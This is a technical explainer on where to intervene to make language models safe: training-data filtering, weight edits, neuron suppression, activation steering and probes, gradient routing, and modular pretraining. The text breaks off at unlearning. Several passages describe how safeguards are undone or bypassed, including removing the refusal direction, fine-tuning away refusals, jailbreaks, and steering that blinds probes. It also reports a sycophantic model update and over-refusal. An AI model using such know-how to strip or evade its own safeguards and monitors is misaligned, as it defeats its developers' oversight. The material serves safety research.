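# Weights, neurons, directions or training data: where to intervene to make a language model safe

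## The four places to intervene and the three tests they face

A large language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot builds its answers by repeatedly picking a token from these predictions. Developers build a network with billions of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure that tunes them on a very large body of text, instead of writing the prediction rules by hand. The finished model can explain a tax form or debug a program, but it may also give competent advice on growing a pathogen or flatter its users, because the procedure does not separate the abilities a developer wants from the rest.

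To keep a dangerous ability out of a model, stop an unwanted behavior, or detect misuse, a developer can intervene in four places: the training data, the model's weights, its individual neurons, and directions in its activations. The details of the techniques vary a lot, but most build on a few simple operations.

### From training data to weights to activations

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. They start out more or less random. Training feeds the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that really comes next, and condenses the error into one number, the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus then supplies a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would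 rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.48.

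In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Both stages change the model's weights in gradient steps, and a document affects the model only through the steps it causes. A virology paper and a cookbook normally change the same weights, so a developer can't simply delete the virology from the finished model. Gradient routing is meant to solve this by letting flagged examples update only a set-aside group of weights, which the developer can delete later. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted for more or less.

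Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone changes them. An activation is a number the model computes while it processes an input, so activations differ from one prompt to the next. The weights and the input together determine the activations, which determine the output.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each of its many layers reads from that vector and adds its output back to it. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A later explainer, *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), follows it in treating each component's contribution as a separate term in a sum.

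Layers come in two types. Attention layers carry information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token by itself, in two moves:

a = φ(W_up h + b_up), then output = W_down a + b_down

The vector h is what the layer reads from the residual stream. The Ws are matrices of weights, the bs are lists of constants called biases, and φ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry of the middle vector a. It has its own input weights (one row of W_up) and a fixed output vector (one column of W_down), and it adds its activation times that output vector to the layer's output. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models, each neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies the results, but the output side works the same way.

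A direction is a vector in activation space that stands for a concept or a behaviour, and it usually mixes many neurons. The idea that such vectors exist goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rely only on a weak form of it: approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work. There are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The standard recipe for finding a direction uses two sets of prompts, one that elicits the behaviour and one that does not. The developer records the activations on both, averages each set, and subtracts:

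v = mean of h over prompts with the behaviour − mean of h over prompts without it

Researchers dispute whether neurons or directions make the better unit for this kind of work.

### The basic operations

The simplest way to intervene on training data is to delete some of it. A classifier gives each document x a score s(x), high for harmless text and low for hazardous text, and the developer drops everything that scores below a threshold τ. Raising τ removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on restricting what models can do, that this approach needs near-perfect recall. The filter has to find almost every document that could teach the hazardous ability, and if it misses too many, the remedy is to train again on a new selection.

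A developer can change a model's weights by multiplying a weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a mask M of ones and zeros, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged: W′ = M ⊙ W. More often, the developer continues training, and the gradient steps change the weights by ΔW: W′ = W + ΔW.

Switching off a neuron means setting its activation to zero, whatever the input. *SEDATE* (2026) describes a gentler method, which picks out neurons that fire more often on aggressive text and computes a signal from them at every token. The method leaves the model unchanged unless the signal exceeds a threshold calibrated on harmless text. Above that threshold, it suppresses the neurons and also redirects the model towards a safer continuation, because suppressing an activation doesn't determine what the model should write instead.

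Directions can be used in three ways. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Removal subtracts the part of h that lies along v, leaving h − (v·h)v, where v·h is the dot product and v has length one. A linear probe measures the activations without changing them. It computes σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned from labelled examples and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to the range 0 to 1, so the result can serve as a probability.

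| Place | Basic operation | Formula | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Delete low-scoring documents | keep x if s(x) ≥ τ | Before training |
| Weights | Zero selected weights | W′ = M ⊙ W | Once, in the stored file |
| Neuron | Switch the neuron off | aᵢ = 0 | While the model runs |
| Direction | Steer | h + αv | While the model runs |
| Direction | Remove | h − (v·h)v | While the model runs |
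| Direction | Probe | σ(w·h + b) | While the model runs |

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the operations do. Let h = (3, 4), and let v = (1, 0) be the direction for some unwanted behaviour. Steering with α = 2 gives (3, 4) + 2·(1, 0) = (5, 4). For removal, the dot product v·h is 3, so the result is (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). Neither operation changes the second coordinate. On the original vector, a probe with w = v and b = −2 computes 3 − 2 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, a moderately confident "present". The same probe would give about 0.95 on the steered vector and about 0.12 after removal. Removing a direction therefore also stops a probe that depends on it from detecting the behaviour, which matters to anyone who plans to use both.

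Suppose one neuron, with activation 2 and output vector (1, 1), contributed (2, 2) to the original h, and the rest of the model contributed (1, 2). Switching that neuron off leaves (1, 2). Some of the unwanted direction remains because other components also contributed to it, and the second coordinate has unintentionally fallen from 4 to 2. Neurons that each corresponded to a single concept would not cause this problem.

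The strength α has no universal scale. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at whatever length the averaging produces, while other researchers first scale them to length one, so an α of 2 may be a much stronger intervention in one experiment than in another.

### How the four places are linked

An intervention at one place often has an exact equivalent at another. Suppose a single layer computes h = Wz + b from its input z. Steering adds a vector αv to the output, giving Wz + b + αv, which equals Wz + (b + αv). Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Steering Works* that adding the same vector on every input is therefore equivalent to changing the bias, which is itself a weight. In the example, a bias of (0, 0) becomes (2, 0).

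This is compatible with the statement in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". There, "weights" means the matrix W, whose contribution always depends on z and so cannot supply a constant. A bias can supply one, but the Llama models, among others, have no biases in these layers, so a developer would have to add one.

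Unlike steering, a change to W adds an amount, ΔW z, that varies with the input. Suppose a layer passes its input through unchanged, and we add a ΔW that adds half of the input's second coordinate to the first. The input (3, 4) becomes (5, 4), as it did under steering, but (3, 0) stays (3, 0), where steering would have produced (5, 0). This ΔW is a small example of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by restricting the change to a product of thin matrices. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes the thinnest version of LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Fine-tuning can therefore learn to change the layer's output for some prompts and not others, which a constant vector cannot do.

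Removal also depends on the input, since the amount it subtracts is v·h, but it can still be built into the weight matrix because it is linear. Replacing W with W − vvᵀW has the same effect as projecting v out of the layer's output. With v = (1, 0), the edit sets the top row of W to zero. To keep the direction out of the residual stream, a developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers. Permanently switching off a neuron is likewise equivalent to setting its column in W_down to zero.

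Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two kinds of change more generally. They showed that, for small changes, altering the weights of a feed-forward layer has an effect of the same form as altering the activations that enter it, apart from one term that comes from the output matrix. Steering after the layer can make up for that term. They then trained small, input-dependent adjustments at the end of each block of layers and came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04 per cent of the parameters.

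The two kinds of change still differ in some ways. A block outputs x + F(x), the sum of its input and the feed-forward layer's output. If F is ReLU and x = −2, then F(x) is zero, and rescaling the layer's output does nothing. Rescaling the sum does change the result, but it cannot treat x and F(x) separately. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of change together beat training either one alone by up to 3.8 per cent, provided that a constraint kept them from learning the same thing.

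The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that a developer finds by the averaging method above. Projecting the activations at the end of a prompt onto such a vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. Subtracting the vector from the activations weakens the trait. Adding it during fine-tuning keeps training from pushing the weights toward the trait. Developers can also use the vector to screen training data, by flagging examples whose activations differ from the base model's along that direction.

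Because the operations are so closely related, they all make the model less coherent when applied too strongly. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of fine-tuning, LoRA and steering on two mid-sized open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured both the pull towards a target concept and the ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer. Every method gave much the same curves. The pull grew roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while coherence was highest near zero strength and declined with stronger pushes. Choosing steering over fine-tuning therefore does not by itself avoid the damage. Xu and colleagues argue that strong pushes carry the activations outside the region in which the later layers learned to work. This explanation fits the curves well, but they assumed such a region and did not observe it.

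### Three tests

An intervention that works in a demonstration may still be useless as a safeguard. Its usefulness depends on whether it generalizes, whether it resists being undone or bypassed, and whether anyone can verify it.

**Generalization** means that an intervention's effect carries over to cases the developer did not use to build it: new phrasings, other languages, longer conversations, other types of task. *SEDATE* shows why this matters for neurons. If different languages share the neurons behind aggressive text, one intervention may cover them all; otherwise, developers may need one for each language. Siddiqui and colleagues note that edits targeting a particular fact tend to generalize poorly because they are local. An effect can also spread too far, as when training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar. Ostermann and colleagues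 treat avoiding this as a separate criterion, specificity. A fair test of generalization has to measure both, because a model that refuses every request would pass a test that used only harmful ones.

**Resistance** is how hard it is to undo or bypass an intervention. Undoing it means changing the model until the effect disappears, for instance with further fine-tuning, and the natural measure is how many steps or tokens, or how much computation or money, it takes to restore the ability. An intervention can also be bypassed while it is still in place. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, do this, and one competition cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. A user can also bypass a training data filter by pasting the missing document into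 the prompt.

Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish suppression, which hides an ability, from removal, which erases it. Steering can only suppress an ability. Data filtering and unlearning (changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge) aim to erase it, but several experiments have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that later came back.

Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility as a merit. It is one when adapting a model to a task, because the developer can switch steering off without leaving a trace. It is a weakness in a safeguard when someone other than the developer can switch the safeguard off. Ostermann and colleagues also rate fine-tuning as hard to reverse, which is true only in the sense that nobody can recover the exact old weights without a copy, since the old behaviour is often much easier to recover.

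**Verifiability** concerns who can confirm that an intervention took place and still works, and what access they need. Someone who can only send prompts sees only the model's behaviour. An auditor with the weights can run probes, compare the file with an earlier version and try to restore the ability by fine-tuning. To confirm that a developer filtered the training data, an auditor needs the data or trustworthy records of it, but most developers who publish weights publish neither the dataset nor the training code. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a possible compromise in which evaluators test a model without direct access to its parameters and the developer does not learn exactly which tests they ran, but it adds that practice lags well behind what is technically possible.

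Access to the weights does not settle the question either. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five open models to remove the direction for refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary instruction dataset in which, by their estimate, about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose back to 61 per cent on average, yet across all their runs, further training reversed only about 0.4 per cent of the edit. The refusals had returned by a different mechanism, and an inspector who compared only the edited weights would have missed the change in behaviour. The behaviour that returned in this experiment was desirable, and the models had already learned it before the edit. The result may not carry over to knowledge a model never had, but it is a good reason to retest behaviour after every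 round of training.

### Why open and closed models face different threats

How much resistance a safeguard needs depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several intermediate levels of access, including interfaces that let customers fine-tune a closed model without receiving its weights.

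Users of a closed model are mostly limited to trying to bypass its safeguards. The developer can put filters around the model, run probes on its activations, suspend accounts and withdraw a version that misbehaves. For example, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. Anyone with a copy can delete the filters and the steering code and fine-tune away the refusals, all without being observed. Casper and colleagues write that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make doing so require a lot of both.

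Keeping a model's weights closed only partly protects it from modification by outsiders. Researchers have used fine-tuning interfaces to remove safeguards from closed models, and someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything with them that users of open-weight models can do with theirs. The *International AI Safety Report* states that no confirmed public case of such a theft was known as of December 2025.

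Open models are also only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on a general index on 3 December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. An ability now found only in monitored closed models may be available in a downloadable model within a year.

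### Where researchers would put the effort

Some researchers would focus on filtering the training data. An attacker cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned, or switch off a filter that was applied before training. The *Singapore Consensus* describes data curation as the current state of the art for making models resistant to tampering, and Siddiqui and colleagues regard it as the most robust defence for open-weight models. However, the filter must catch nearly all the dangerous material, and retraining from scratch after a mistake is expensive. Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge. For example, vaccine research and pathogen design draw on the same virology.

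Work on localizing knowledge in the weights is motivated by the recall problem. If no filter catches everything, developers would benefit from a method that tolerates imperfect labels and gathers the unwanted ability in one place, where they can remove it. Advocates of monitoring would leave the ability in the model and watch the activations for signs of misuse, so the vaccine researcher can still get help. Some frontier developers already monitor model internals, though the *Singapore Consensus* says it is unclear how often interpretability methods outperform simpler ones. Monitoring also works only while the developer runs the model.

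Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control as setting hard limits on what a model can do, whatever the context. They want developers to pursue it separately from alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. They recommend combining three layers of control, since each fails in its own way. The data layer shapes what the model learns, the learning layer changes its weights or activations, and the system layer surrounds the finished model with filters, monitors and access rules.

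Some object that a well-aligned model would decline harmful requests anyway. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that alignment depends on context, and that attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as, for example, a teaching exercise. Others doubt that anyone can remove knowledge that is spread through the whole network without harming general reasoning. The reply to them is that even imperfect removal makes attacks take more effort, and most attackers have limited resources.

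The second reply is convincing for most attackers but much less so for a well-funded one who has the weights. The case for stacking also assumes that each layer adds protection, but layers may sometimes interfere with each other. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves cite work suggesting that a model which has seen no examples of a bad behaviour forms a poorer internal representation of it, which makes the behaviour harder for later methods to target. An open-weight release has no system layer, so its safety depends entirely on the data and the weights.

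## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer who does not want a model to know how to make a virus more transmissible can filter the training data, localize the knowledge in a reserved group of weights during training and then delete those weights, or use unlearning on the finished model. Unlearning takes the least compute to try, because filtering and localization normally require training the model from the start.

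Researchers usually experiment with a stand-in for weapons knowledge, such as medicine, biology or Spanish. The forget set is the material that the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Many researchers also use WMDP, an expert-written multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Others measure the model's loss on text from the forget set, where a higher loss means that the model has learned less.

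### The classifier and its threshold

Two fractions describe how well a filter's classifier and threshold work together:

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

A stricter threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because it also removes documents that the classifier scored as less likely to be dangerous. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

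In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to detect biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has a precision of 44 per cent at a recall of 98 per cent. If a filter with those rates flags 80,000 out of one million documents, 35,200 of the flagged documents are hazardous and 44,800 are harmless. The 35,200 are 98 per cent of the roughly 35,900 hazardous documents in the collection, so the filter misses about 700.

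Real training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents. At the same rates, filtering a set of 500 million would remove 22.4 million harmless documents and leave about 360,000 hazardous ones. It is uncertain whether that many would teach a model anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so larger training sets would need better classifiers. However, attackers write poisoned documents to have as much effect as possible, and a virology paper that the filter misses probably has less.

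### Filtering whole documents

The classifier also has to use little computation, because it may have to read trillions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered in two stages. They had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then used a simple text search to pass any training document that contained fewer than two of the terms. This cleared about 92 per cent of the documents. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then judge the rest. The whole pipeline used less than 1 per cent of the computation that went into training.

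They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The final stage covered the last 50 billion tokens and used more high-quality and specialist text. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used the classifier to put harmless documents back, which cut the removals to 4.96 per cent. The keyword list alone caused the loss of over 8 per cent of the data, which Shilov and colleagues wrongly attribute to the classifier's low precision.

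The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The filtered models did worse on the multiple-choice version, though they seemed to retain some knowledge. On a version without answer options, where the model has to complete a statement, they did no better than chance. This version is probably the better measure, because a model can sometimes pick the right option from its wording. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

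Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The simplest checked text against a list of names. Another trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The best classifier in the study's test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content (F1 of 0.96), but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

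Chen and colleagues then tried using the small model to flag documents and Sonnet to check the ones it flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web pages. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and the only sure test is to train a model on the filtered data.

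Using only the small classifier as a filter, they trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25), or one third, of the model's accuracy above chance. The drop is larger than the margin of error of 0.4 points, but it amounts to about three questions in a hundred, and the unfiltered model's score was already low. Results in mathematics were noisy, but no other benchmark dropped significantly.

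### Filtering single tokens

Dangerous sentences can appear in harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages, although its developers had selected English text. A document filter has to either keep such a page or throw away all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their training loss is a sum over tokens:

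L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, so the model still receives flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. A stricter variant also replaces each flagged token with a neutral placeholder, removing it from the context too.

The forget set was medicine, and the retain set was biology and other subjects. To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of directions, many of which have a recognizable meaning. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical directions, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens. The researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels, which achieved an F1 score of 0.89. It reads the text before and after each token, because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical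 or a computer security term.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the placeholder-trained model's loss on medical text, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered model's. These ratios make the difference in knowledge look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate gap in loss becomes an enormous gap in computation. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores dropped slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects.

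When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest. A large enough model can relearn the retained subjects from what remains. But strict thresholds also made the models worse in every area.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering medical knowledge out of the training data makes it harder to teach a model correct refusals, as earlier studies had found for toxic text. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and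 Radford think the models trained with placeholders only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, those models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse one and discuss the other.

### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering removes examples of a skill from the training data, but a model may still learn part of it from the remaining data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this effect in chess models. They trained models on games without any checks (attacks on the king, which a player must answer), then tested them on positions with a check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the human player's move first in 65 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on all games.

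But the models had not learned the whole skill. In a related experiment, a model read games with checks but received no training signal on the replies. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary model. It had learned which replies were good, but not that it had to reply. If the same is true of dangerous skills, a filter might remove only a piece that a knowledgeable user could supply.

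Marosi and Antal also found a formula for the size of the effect. Let f be the fraction of the skill's examples that stays in training. Let r be the odds of a correct response from a model trained on none of the examples, divided by the odds from a model trained on all of them. Then:

odds with fraction f ÷ odds with all examples = f + (1 − f) r

Early in training, r was about 0.13 for chess. If a filter leaves 10 per cent of the examples, the odds of a legal reply are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 22 per cent of what they would be without the filter. As the models improved at chess in general, r fell to about 0.014, and the same filter reduced the odds to 11 per cent of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model kept getting better at answering checks, but the unfiltered one improved faster. This is how a filter can become "more effective" with scale while the filtered model grows more capable.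 The formula also worked for a 7-billion-parameter text model whose training data was missing most examples of capital cities. For most of the other skills tested, it needed an extra fitted parameter.

In a more realistic test, Marosi and Antal cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their normal share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for the unfiltered model, and 18 per cent of the short programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45 per cent. Its training data still included all the documents about other programming languages, which have much in common with Rust. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability but does not prevent it.

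Filtering also matters for protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. These models help biologists design new molecules but could also help someone design a pathogen, and their developers usually publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. They then tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

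The average hides large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. Its ranking of mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly changed. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more ability to lose there. A developer worried about pandemic influenza should test influenza separately, since the average could make a model look safer on influenza than it is.

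Filtering seems to work much worse against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues compared the published results and found durable effects where developers filtered an entire scientific field, but not where they filtered toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. They also suggest that some exposure to abuse may even help a model learn what to avoid. This explanation fits the results so far.

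### Localizing knowledge during training

Gradient routing depends less than filtering on finding every hazardous document. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers. After they deleted those neurons, the model's loss rose far more on hazardous biology than on ordinary web text, and the effect extended well beyond the 20 tokens.

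Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of every layer for the forget set. In their largest model, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. All other weights belong to the retain set. A classifier then sorts the training data into three groups: examples it is confident are hazardous, examples it is confident are safe, and everything else, which stays unlabelled. The group determines what each example can change:

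| Training example | Weights the model uses | Weights the step updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hazardous | All | Only the set-aside weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently safe | All except the set-aside ones, which count as zero | Only the other weights |

For example, an ordinary weight might start at 0.50 with a gradient of 2, and a set-aside weight at 0.20 with a gradient of 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, a flagged example leaves the ordinary weight at 0.50 and moves the set-aside weight to 0.17. An unlabelled example would instead move them to 0.48 and 0.17. A safe example moves only the ordinary weight. The model runs without the set-aside weights on safe examples, so the ordinary weight's gradient would differ somewhat in practice, and the model learns to manage without the set-aside weights. When training ends, the developer sets every set-aside weight to zero.

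The method's advantage over filtering is that it can also work on hazardous examples that the classifier misses. Once the set-aside weights start to specialize in the hazardous subject, they contribute most to the model's predictions on similar text, so unlabeled hazardous examples also update them heavily. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested for it by measuring gradients in a trained model with all masking switched off. Text from the forget set mainly updated the set-aside weights, and text from the retain set mainly updated the others.

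In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on short children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide the labels of any share of the Spanish ones. With a filter, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. With SGTM, the loss on Spanish fell much more slowly as the missed share grew. When 1 per cent of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter did, but the model was slightly worse at English, about as good as a filtered model after 80 per cent of its training.

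Leakage expresses the knowledge left after the deletion as a share of the unlabelled text the model saw. When 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 per cent by definition. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but it would have to continue over a very long range to reach frontier models, which are thousands of times larger.

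The second experiment used data with naturally occurring labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology that isn't labelled as biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also kept some of the medicine and chemistry knowledge that the strict filter removed.

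SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent, which would be quite expensive in a frontier training run. Shilov and colleagues also point out that they measured only loss. Their models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so nobody knows whether a model trained with SGTM would fail at a dangerous task.

Both experiments used conventional transformers, but many large models are mixtures of experts. In these, a router sends each token to a few of many separate feed-forward blocks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to these models. During the relocation phase, the attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen. Hazardous tokens update only a chosen group of experts, and general tokens update only the original ones, which have to work without the chosen group. The hazardous knowledge already in the original experts is supposed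 to decay because nothing in the training reinforces it. A developer could then remove whole experts, which may be easier to manage than scattered neurons.

### Several versions of one model

Another benefit of localization is that the developer gets two models. The full model can help a vaccine researcher, and the developer can give everyone the version with the dangerous knowledge deleted. To get both by filtering, a developer has to train twice or continue training the filtered model on the missing data.

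Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is a sum:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the main block, which is always on, and each m is 1 or 0 depending on whether the developer switches that module on. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module. GRAM is less strict than SGTM because the same text may also update the shared weights, with a probability the developer chooses (one half in the main experiment). Training on ordinary text sometimes includes a random module, so that the main block learns to work with or without it. With four modules, a single training run provides 2⁴ = 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

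Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. They compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data, and reported how much of the ordinary model's training would have reached the same loss. When all the data was labeled, GRAM and filtering gave similar results. So did a simpler approach, which trains a base model on filtered data and then adds a small LoRA adapter for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, though, the adapters interfered with each other when several were active.

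The results diverged when only half of the training data had labels. On the subjects that a model was supposed to lack, models trained with filtering or LoRA did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60 per cent. It was still that high partly because much of the loss on a virology paper, for example, depends on general English, which every version learns.

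Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion was unusually high, which they attribute to how its training settings interact with model size. They don't know whether the separation would last through post-training, which every commercial model goes through, and they concede that no method can cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

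The developer of a closed model can keep the modules and switch them on for approved users. In an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the modules from the file, since anyone could switch them back on. The complete version would still exist on the developer's servers, where someone might steal it.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous knowledge in a single model. During continued pretraining, the method puts a special marker before each hazardous sentence, so that the model learns both the material and that it is hazardous. Chen and colleagues object to an older form of this idea, which marks training text by quality. They argue that the model still acquires the harmful knowledge and that a jailbreak might bring it out. The objection also applies here, and it is most serious for open-weight models.

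### Unlearning after training

Developers often discover a problem only when training is over. The most direct form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the usual step on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

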